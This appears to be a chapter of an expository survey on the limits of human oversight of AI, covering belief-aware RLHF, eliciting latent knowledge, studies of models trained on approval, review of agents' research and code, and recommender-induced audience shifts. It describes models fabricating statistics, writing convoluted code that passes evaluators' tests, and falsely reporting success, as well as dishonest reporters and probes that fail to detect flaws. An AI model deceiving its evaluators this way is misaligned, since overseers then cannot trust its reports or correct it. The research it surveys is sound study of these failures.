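Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's ratings as judgements of what happened, when she is judging what she thinks happened. If the designers knew what she believed, they could correct for it. In the robot hand example, they could treat her approval as approval of grasping the ball and train the hand to do that.

This works in some cases and fails in others. Return to the silent log with a suspicion of 0.3. Even if the designers know this figure exactly, her mark gives them one equation with two unknowns:

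$$0.7 \, V(\text{untouched}) + 0.3 \, V(\text{hidden failure}) = -0.6$$

The equation holds for the true values, which are 0 for leaving the system alone and −2 for hiding a failure. It also holds for −1.2 and +0.8, and an agent trained on those values would prefer hiding a failure to leaving the system alone. More marks on silent logs don't help, because they repeat the same equation. A mark on one log that could come only from an untouched system would determine both values.

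Lang and colleagues proved the general version, without needing deterministic observations. Treat $B$ as a matrix that turns the true values of histories into the evaluator's approval of what she sees. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards for single states into values for whole histories by adding them up. Unlimited feedback, correctly interpreted, determines $V$ up to a constant and up to any element of

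$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The kernel, $\ker B$, contains every change to the values that leaves her approval unchanged. The image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains the values that can arise from adding up rewards. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, feedback recovers the true values. Otherwise, no learning method can find them from feedback alone, however much there is.

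In the paper's NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because the other logs show what every other step is worth compared with stopping, which leaves only one unknown in the silent log. The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, a value of 20 for suppressing errors and 0 for not suppressing them fits her choices as well as 10 for each. An agent trained on the values 20 and 0 would suppress errors every time.

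Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator, using its exact choice probabilities as training data. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four settings, while RLHF with the correct belief model chose the best action in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because their theory left several answers open. In a separate test, they varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding. The agent switched from hiding failures to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted, and the NumPy agent did so with four exceptions. These results confirm the algebra in two toy problems that did not involve people. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which optimising some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly gives worse results than optimising plain approval.

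### Two assumptions about what people know

In the model, the evaluator doesn't know how the agent behaves. If she knew this fully, and reasoned perfectly about a world she understood, average approval would equal average true value and the problem would disappear. She would know, for instance, that this agent hides every failure and never leaves a system alone, so she would read a silent log as a failure and give it −2. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a person who knew that much about the agent would have little need to look at the log. Partial knowledge should still help. If the editor learned that similar feeds lost a tenth of their readers last year, she would give this one a lower score, even though her sample looked no different.

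A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that labellers' beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences. The paper gives the example of two routes, a faster one that suits a skilled agent and a slower one that is better for an agent that makes mistakes. A labeller who overrates the agent will prefer the faster route, and training may then produce an agent that does worse than if she had chosen the slower one. A better view of the routes wouldn't correct her mistake, because she can already see both and is wrong about what the agent will do after training.

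The correction also assumes, less plausibly, that the designers know the evaluator's belief. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a probability for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and colleagues proved that if the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But the proportion can be large. Suppose the designers know that an untouched system is worth 0, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 1% chance of hiding a failure, but they assume she thinks 2%. If a hidden failure is worth −2 to her, she gives a silent log a mark of −0.02, and the designers infer that a hidden failure is worth only −1. That is no worse than a visible failure, so the agent has no reason to report one.

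Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the installation failed". The evaluator's approval is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each weighted by how much she likes it. Her feedback then determines the true values if the features of every possible history are a weighted combination of the feature beliefs that her observations produce. For this condition to hold, she must sometimes believe that a bad feature is present if it can ever occur, but she doesn't have to detect every case. For example, if no sample ever makes the editor think that readers have left, her marks contain no information about how much she would mind.

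The designers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a richer model will do if it can represent everything in hers and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The second condition is harder to meet because a richer model has more unknowns. They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. Suppose a reward function gives +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in the same position flipped top to bottom. She can't tell the two positions apart, so her feedback can't rule this reward function out. The ambiguity disappears if the designers also assume that she doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

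To apply this to real systems, Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal representations as the list of features. The designers would train a linear function to predict the evaluator's marks from the model's representation of what she saw, then apply the same function to the model's representation of what really happened. If she approved because she thought the hand was grasping the ball, the function should score real grasping highly. The model would need to share her blind spots when it represents what she saw. Their suggestions include prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it.

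When the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the proposal amounts to ordinary RLHF, except that while the reward model learns from her ratings, it receives only the information she had. This change takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

### Asking the agent

An alternative is to get the missing facts from the agent. The editor would like to know who has stopped visiting, and the recommender's predictions of clicks may well depend on that. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a system to report such facts. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, published the paper, which uses the example of an AI system that protects a vault against thieves.

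The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. So the designers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases where they aren't.

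At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and score equally. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and such cases aren't in the training data because nobody could label them reliably. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

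It is an open question whether training would produce a system that translates what the predictor represents or one that imitates a person's reasoning. One reason for optimism is that the predictor already represents what is happening, so translating may be the most natural way to answer. But its concepts may be quite unlike ours. For example, it might represent what occupies each point in space, where a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. If translating between the two is complicated enough, imitating a person could be simpler. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend adding more cameras, which would help, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI system finds ways around them.

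The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions, and *ELK prize results* illustrates how proposals can fail. One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator should ignore that state. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by using the state as a source of randomness to choose among explanations that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the state but reveal none of the predictor's hidden knowledge.

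In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped for significant progress within a year, but the problem is still open in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally for pessimism. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn, every agent that performs robustly well is dishonest and reports what the evaluator would conclude. If she makes none in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce the same dishonest agent. This second result is weaker than the title suggests, because it assumes that training favours no agent over another that does equally well. The result would not apply to a method that favoured truthful agents for some other reason, although the direct translator argument already showed that such a preference is hard to guarantee.

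Some evidence is encouraging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that track truth without supervising the model on those internal states. A model often has the knowledge before it expresses it. The paper proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, including that quality in its input, and asking in deployment for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model learns how judgements change as evaluators improve and extends that trend. But it might learn only what the best evaluator in its training data would say, and the training data alone can't rule this out. To tell which it had learned, researchers would need cases where they know the truth and even that best evaluator is fooled.

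## How often do people approve wrong work?

The theory so far predicts that an agent trained on approval will produce wrong work that looks right. To test this, researchers need tasks with an answer key that the evaluators can't see. They can then measure the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right) before and after training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reading and programming. In the reading task, a language model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote solutions to difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and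 a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about passages of this kind. The other used a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

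For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. Passing these tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

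The evaluators were more capable than a random crowd. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after rejecting applicants who did badly in a trial. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

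| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly changed. Out of 100 wrong programs, the evaluators would have accepted about 30 before the model's training and 48 after it. On the reading questions, which had two possible answers, evaluators who read the task-specific version's arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

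Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model failing on different problems. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for 90% of the programmers, but there were only ten programmers, and the result for them barely reaches conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.049$).

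As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward based on the answer key. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. So training made the models more misleading because the other rewards gave points for something other than being right, not because it used reinforcement learning.

### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading task, the model made up evidence before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing afterwards. In one case it argued that a shift to open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and supported this with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if genuine, the figures wouldn't have supported the answer, because they were about the benefit to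 national economies.

Training also made the arguments more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which even a hurried reader notices. The trained model stuck to its answer, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for places where unusual input would crash the program, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes. It also wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small named functions that let a reader check one step at a time. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's version passed 26.8%. The evaluator could easily find the fault in the original model's program because it was in a short function of its own. The trained model's program was too convoluted to follow, so the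 evaluator wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all.

The model had no access to the evaluators' tests. Training rewarded it only for passing two easy tests, but that was apparently enough for it to learn to write programs that pass most of the tests a person would think of in ten minutes.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier built a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and tested it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe identified the flawed one about 99% of the time. Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to their own model, but even with the best settings they found, it did little better than chance.

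They conclude that accidental flaws may be inherently different from flaws that researchers plant. One plausible reason is that a planted flaw makes the model behave differently when a trigger is present, which leaves a clear difference in its internal activity. A model that has merely drifted towards writing programs that pass easy tests has no such trigger. It may not even represent its wrong programs as wrong, in which case a lie detector has nothing to detect.

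### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) explain that they had planned to build on these experiments. When they reran the reading task, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, so they went through the code to find out why.

The software had cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model wasn't given the passage and scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers. The model in training therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could teach little except how to sound convincing.

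Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original experiment. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but some of the original pattern must have depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

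The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, which was the expensive part. On programming, they found milder problems. The software had cut off the ends of about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the programming result.

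*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say many companies cut long inputs during training because few can afford not to. They also say they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. One reader objected that their paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice, and that later work often cites the paper as an example of a problem arising naturally.

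Hiding the passage from the judge is a defensible way to model partial observation, but the paper should have said that this was the purpose. Hiding most of it from the model being trained is much harder to defend, since nobody who wanted correct answers would do that. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF as companies practise it. They are better evidence about what happens when an agent can't get the answer right, or when the reward can't reflect whether it did, as happens in some subtle cases. The programming result seems more reliable, since most of the problem descriptions were complete, though it rests on ten students and a simplified reward.

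The false positive rates are still valid measurements of those evaluators on those outputs, but the evaluators were rushed. They had three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary pace. More time would presumably have helped, since the people who settled the answer key had no time limit. However, much of the feedback that companies use comes from people who spend even less than three minutes, and Wen and colleagues give one minute as an example.

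No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study, either on these models or on the much stronger ones of 2025 and 2026. The closest later result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). After RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This fits the pattern Wen and colleagues describe, but it measures misleading language, not how many wrong answers people believed.

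Newer models still make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI that GPT-5.5 falsely reports success on 29% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Anyone who knows that the task is impossible will immediately recognise the claim as false. The more important figure, how many people would believe the claim without knowing this, is missing.

### Research without an answer key

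Nobody can calculate the news editor's false positive rate, because there is no answer key showing which feeds were bad for readers. Much scientific research also has no answer key when it first appears, and AI agents do a growing share of that research.

Bowkis and colleagues apply this to research on whether AI systems are safe. In the plan they examine, AI agents study the next generation of AI and help people write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't *scheming* (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

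Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. People often misjudge how much these measures reveal, and agents that learn from those judgments will pick up the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make such mistakes too, but claim that an agent's mistakes will be harder to find, partly because training on reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An agent may also go wrong in ways that no reviewer thinks to look for. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might never check the file name.

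Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more faults. If agents start designing the measures of safety as well as optimising for them, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that relies on it. Eventually some arguments may use concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that if an overconfident assessment leads people to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late. Science has always contained errors and has made progress anyway, as when physics abandoned the aether, but they answer that physics could be wrong for a few decades without serious harm. Their argument is convincing for the most dangerous systems and much less so for ordinary research, where somebody can usually run the experiment again.

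None of this is a measurement, and some of it could also support the opposite conclusion. An alien mistake might be easy to spot, as the file name would be to anyone who read it. But one of their reasons holds even if every study is sound within its limits, and a short calculation shows how large its effect can be.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new system isn't scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong at once.

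Suppose, purely for illustration, that before any study there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. If the system is safe, a study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time. If it is scheming, the study gives a reassuring result 45% of the time when the theory behind the study is right, and 90% of the time when the theory is wrong. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

One reassuring study multiplies the odds of scheming by $0.9 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.1 = 0.55$. Someone who treats $n$ such studies as independent will multiply the odds by

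$$0.55^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as the studies pile up. But if all the studies use the same theory, it is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, and the correct factor is

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n + 0.1$$

which never falls below 0.1.

| Reassuring studies | Probability of scheming if each study relies on a separate theory | Probability of scheming if all rely on one theory |
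|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

With ten studies, someone who assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of about 40. She counts one shared risk as ten separate risks, even though she has read each paper correctly and allowed for the chance that its theory is wrong. After about the fifth study, she learns almost nothing from more studies of the same kind, and would learn much more from a single study that didn't need the theory.

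Human researchers can also make this mistake, because they share theories. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents, because copies of one model share training data, weights and reward models. They also point out that reviewers can easily see when two papers use the same technique, but may think two papers are independent when their authors share a blind spot.

### Agents' research before expert reviewers

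There is little direct evidence on how well people judge research by AI agents, but the most careful study so far is rather encouraging about the reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. People who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's answers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

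The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credit for running experiments. It did nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. But the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections, and said they were confident in their verdicts.

They could easily say what was wrong. David Africa found the choice of experiments in the persona paper bizarre and thought the agent had picked its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that, in the other paper, the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "proof by example". Both complained that the writing hid what mattered. A second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions and made nearly all the same kinds of mistake.

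This counts against the pessimistic view, because in both cases people saw that the work was bad, even though the task was open-ended research with no answer key or agreed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agent's code and logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. If anything, the agent dropped its more marketable claims and reported failures.

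This result is only partly reassuring, though. The reviewers had spent months on the question the agent was answering, which almost no reviewer of agents' work will have done. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Many of the faults were obvious, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit. Nobody had trained the agent to win these reviewers' approval, so the study didn't test the mechanism that worries Bowkis and colleagues most.

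Two correct rejections are also weak evidence about the false positive rate. Reviewers who accepted 78% of bad papers would still reject two in a row about 5% of the time. To estimate the rate, someone would have to show reviewers many flawed papers, including some that look good.

The experiment also included many reviews by AI systems. The agent's own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but it buried the serious ones among minor complaints. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach, and it gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had praised its early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the harsher AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected anything, because they had no good agent-written paper to test them on.

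Ordinary expert review is less dependable than review by people who have already worked on the question. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Nobody knows which committee was right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Still, if acceptance depends so much on who reads a paper, it is weak evidence that the paper is correct.

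### People who review agents' code

People review more work by AI agents in coding than in any other field, and the records of open-source projects show how much attention reviewers give it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI software, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with the months up to June 2026.

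The share of changes formally reviewed by someone other than the author had changed little since 2024. It was still about 80% for changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8 points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears if every contributor counts equally. The exception was a small group of accounts that use automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from these accounts, down from about half.

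Compared with early 2024, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code on changes that showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many on changes that didn't. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor began submitting nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as many lines. This inference is rough because the two figures describe somewhat different groups of changes.

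Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors. Code written with AI may contain fewer of the small slips that reviewers used to point out, and automated checks may now catch some of the rest. Bodkin and colleagues present their figures as a sign of reduced attention, not a measure of understanding. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

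*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research on how people supervise agents while the agents work. An agent that asks permission for every step soon causes "approval fatigue", and its user stops reading the requests closely. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan was a reliable guide to what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained had learned to exploit the second assumption. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if companies use people's approvals as training data, careless approvals will shape the agents that people supervise in future.

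These studies show that people take shortcuts when they review agents' work, but they don't measure how many errors people miss. One way to measure this would be to plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team should prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The first team would know where the errors were, so it could count how many the second team missed. But planted errors may be easier to find than the ones that training leaves behind, as they were for the probe. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. Researchers could then use the expert's verdict to count how many errors the non-expert approved, and these would be errors the agent made without being told to.

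## How could anyone tell that a recommender is shifting its users in an undesired direction?

Any harm from the news recommender would be in how it changes its readers, so an expert can't detect it by studying the feeds more closely. Someone has to find out what those changes are, and then decide whether they are bad. Experiments can answer the factual question, but they often need thousands of participants.

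### One click rate, three explanations

Suppose half of the site's readers are moderates, who click on 10% of the articles they see, and half hold extreme views and click on 30%. The overall click rate is 20%. A year later it has risen to 26%, which could have happened in at least three ways.

| What happened | Moderate readers | Extreme readers | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% of readers, clicking on 10% | 50% of readers, clicking on 30% | 20% |
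| Recommendations improved | 50%, clicking on 16% | 50%, clicking on 36% | 26% |
| Moderates left | 20%, clicking on 10% | 80%, clicking on 30% | 26% |
| Moderates became extreme | 20%, clicking on 10% | 80%, clicking on 30% | 26% |

If the recommendations did not improve, the site serves nobody better than before. A user-base shift occurred if moderates left, and a preference shift if they became extreme. Krueger and colleagues call both *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

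Breaking the click rate down by type of reader shows that the improvement is false, since neither type clicks more than before. But it doesn't separate the moderates who left from those who became extreme. To tell them apart, the site has to classify readers when they arrive and track each of them afterwards, including the ones who leave. If it reclassifies everyone each month, a moderate who became extreme will look like one reader lost and another gained.

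A drop in total clicks sometimes reveals that the user base has shifted. If the site starts with 10,000 readers who each see one article a day, and 3,750 moderates leave, the remaining readership is 20% moderate. The click rate rises from 20% to 26%, but daily clicks fall from 2,000 to 1,625. Total clicks no longer reveal the shift if extreme newcomers replace the people who left. With 8,000 extreme readers and 2,000 moderates, for example, daily clicks rise to 2,600, so the site's dashboard shows improvement in both total clicks and click rate.

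### Which training methods exploited the shift

A recommender can cause such shifts by accident. Krueger and colleagues studied when training would lead it to exploit them. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* if training wouldn't produce that behaviour however long it ran. A recommender that learns from one click at a time has an incentive to drive unpredictable readers away, but the incentive may stay hidden because training doesn't credit a recommendation for making later readers easier to predict.

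Two very small tests check whether a program will influence future rounds to improve its later score. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so its best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, so the program can make its later task easier by scoring worse now. In the other test, a player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its past self or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The player is meant to maximise only its current-round score, so it fails the test if it cooperates.

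Ordinary training methods almost never failed either test. *Population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, often did. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

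Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each time the recommender put an article at the top for one type of reader, those readers became more interested in similar articles, and used the site more if the article appealed to them. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. In one version of the experiment, 20 recommenders learned in parallel. In the other, the most accurate also replaced the least accurate every ten steps.

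Replacement made accuracy rise faster. The readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically dominated the audience. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, replacement went with larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and with smaller ones at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can detect that shifting the readers pays. (Moving the recommenders between copies of the simulation, which fixed the small tests, didn't help here.)

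The simulation can't show that real recommenders behave like this. Its designers built the shifts in and call it an extremely crude picture of reality, and the result requires the readership to change faster than individual interests do. But it shows that the stated goal isn't the only thing that matters, since both versions had the same goal and the same articles. A news site that tries several recommenders and keeps whichever gets the most clicks is also copying winners, so it could end up favouring the ones that reshape its readership without anyone intending it.

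### Why marks on articles can't reveal a shift

A single recommendation shifts a user very little. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), participants saw an average of 158 posts a day on X, or about 7,700 in seven weeks. If the feed moved a reader's opinion by 0.05 standard deviations in that time, the average post would have moved it by about six millionths of a standard deviation. An editor marking a single post could not notice an effect that small, and most of it comes after she has given her mark.

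Small shifts matter when they affect many people. If opinions follow a normal distribution and the public is evenly split on an issue, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves about 2% of people from one side to the other, or 20,000 out of a million readers.

Users can't be relied on to report the change. Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds for a week, and 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience. Comparing users before and after doesn't work either, because they also change for reasons unrelated to the site. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed a recommender to keep up with such changes, which they say can be caused by pregnancy or major news events, for example. They left the influence of past clicks on later preferences out of their model, partly because that influence is hard to infer from click records alone.

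What the site needs is a comparison group. It can randomly choose some readers to get the recommender and others to get something else, then survey both groups. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ standard deviations. The number of people it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

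This gives about 6,300 people per group for a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 39,000 for a shift of 0.02. Effects this small are realistic. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines several studies in which people deactivated their accounts, and estimates that leaving the platform altogether raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations.

Surveying people before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. If their earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, the site can subtract much of the variation between people and detect a shift of 0.05 with only about 2,300 people per group.

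The comparison must also survey people who stop visiting. Suppose the recommender drives away a tenth of the moderate readers in its group and changes nobody's mind. Extreme readers then make up 52.6% of those who remain, compared with 50% in the other group. In a survey of current readers, this looks like a preference shift of about 0.05 standard deviations, but it comes entirely from the change in who still visits.

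### When readers influence one another

A two-group experiment assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false on a social network. In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues describe two experiments in which Facebook showed US users a reminder to vote on election day. They estimate that the 2010 reminder directly brought 60,000 more people to the polls, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it. In 2012 the estimates were 90,000 directly and 180,000 through friends.

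Suppose a recommender moves a reader's opinion by $d$ directly, and by a further $s$ if all her friends use it too. If a random half of users get the recommender, about half of everyone's friends have it, so both groups pick up roughly $s/2$ from their friends. Comparing the groups cancels this out and leaves only $d$, but giving the recommender to everyone would have an effect of $d + s$. If $s$ is twice as large as $d$, as in the 2012 voting estimates, the experiment would detect a third of the full effect. Political opinions may spread less readily than voting, so the true ratio could be quite different, but experiments like this usually underestimate the full effect when friends influence each other in the same direction.

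Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving everyone in a town or circle of friends the same feed. This requires a bigger sample, because people in such groups tend to be alike. With groups of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05 between members' opinions, detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 37,000 people on each side instead of 6,300.

Small effects are hard to measure even with very large samples. Jones and colleagues matched 15 million Facebook users to voting records in 2012, and estimated that messages encouraging people to vote directly raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.44, partly because only about 150,000 of those users received no message. Before the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the interval included zero.

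### Experiments on real feeds

Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, together ran the best-known experiments during the 2020 US election. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that they show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

In one of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, participants spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw quite different material, but their political knowledge, hostility towards the other party and views on issues didn't change significantly.

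Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users, also for three months. For some of them, the feed demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group. None of eight measures of political attitudes, including belief in false claims, changed detectably. Meta could not block publication of the results.

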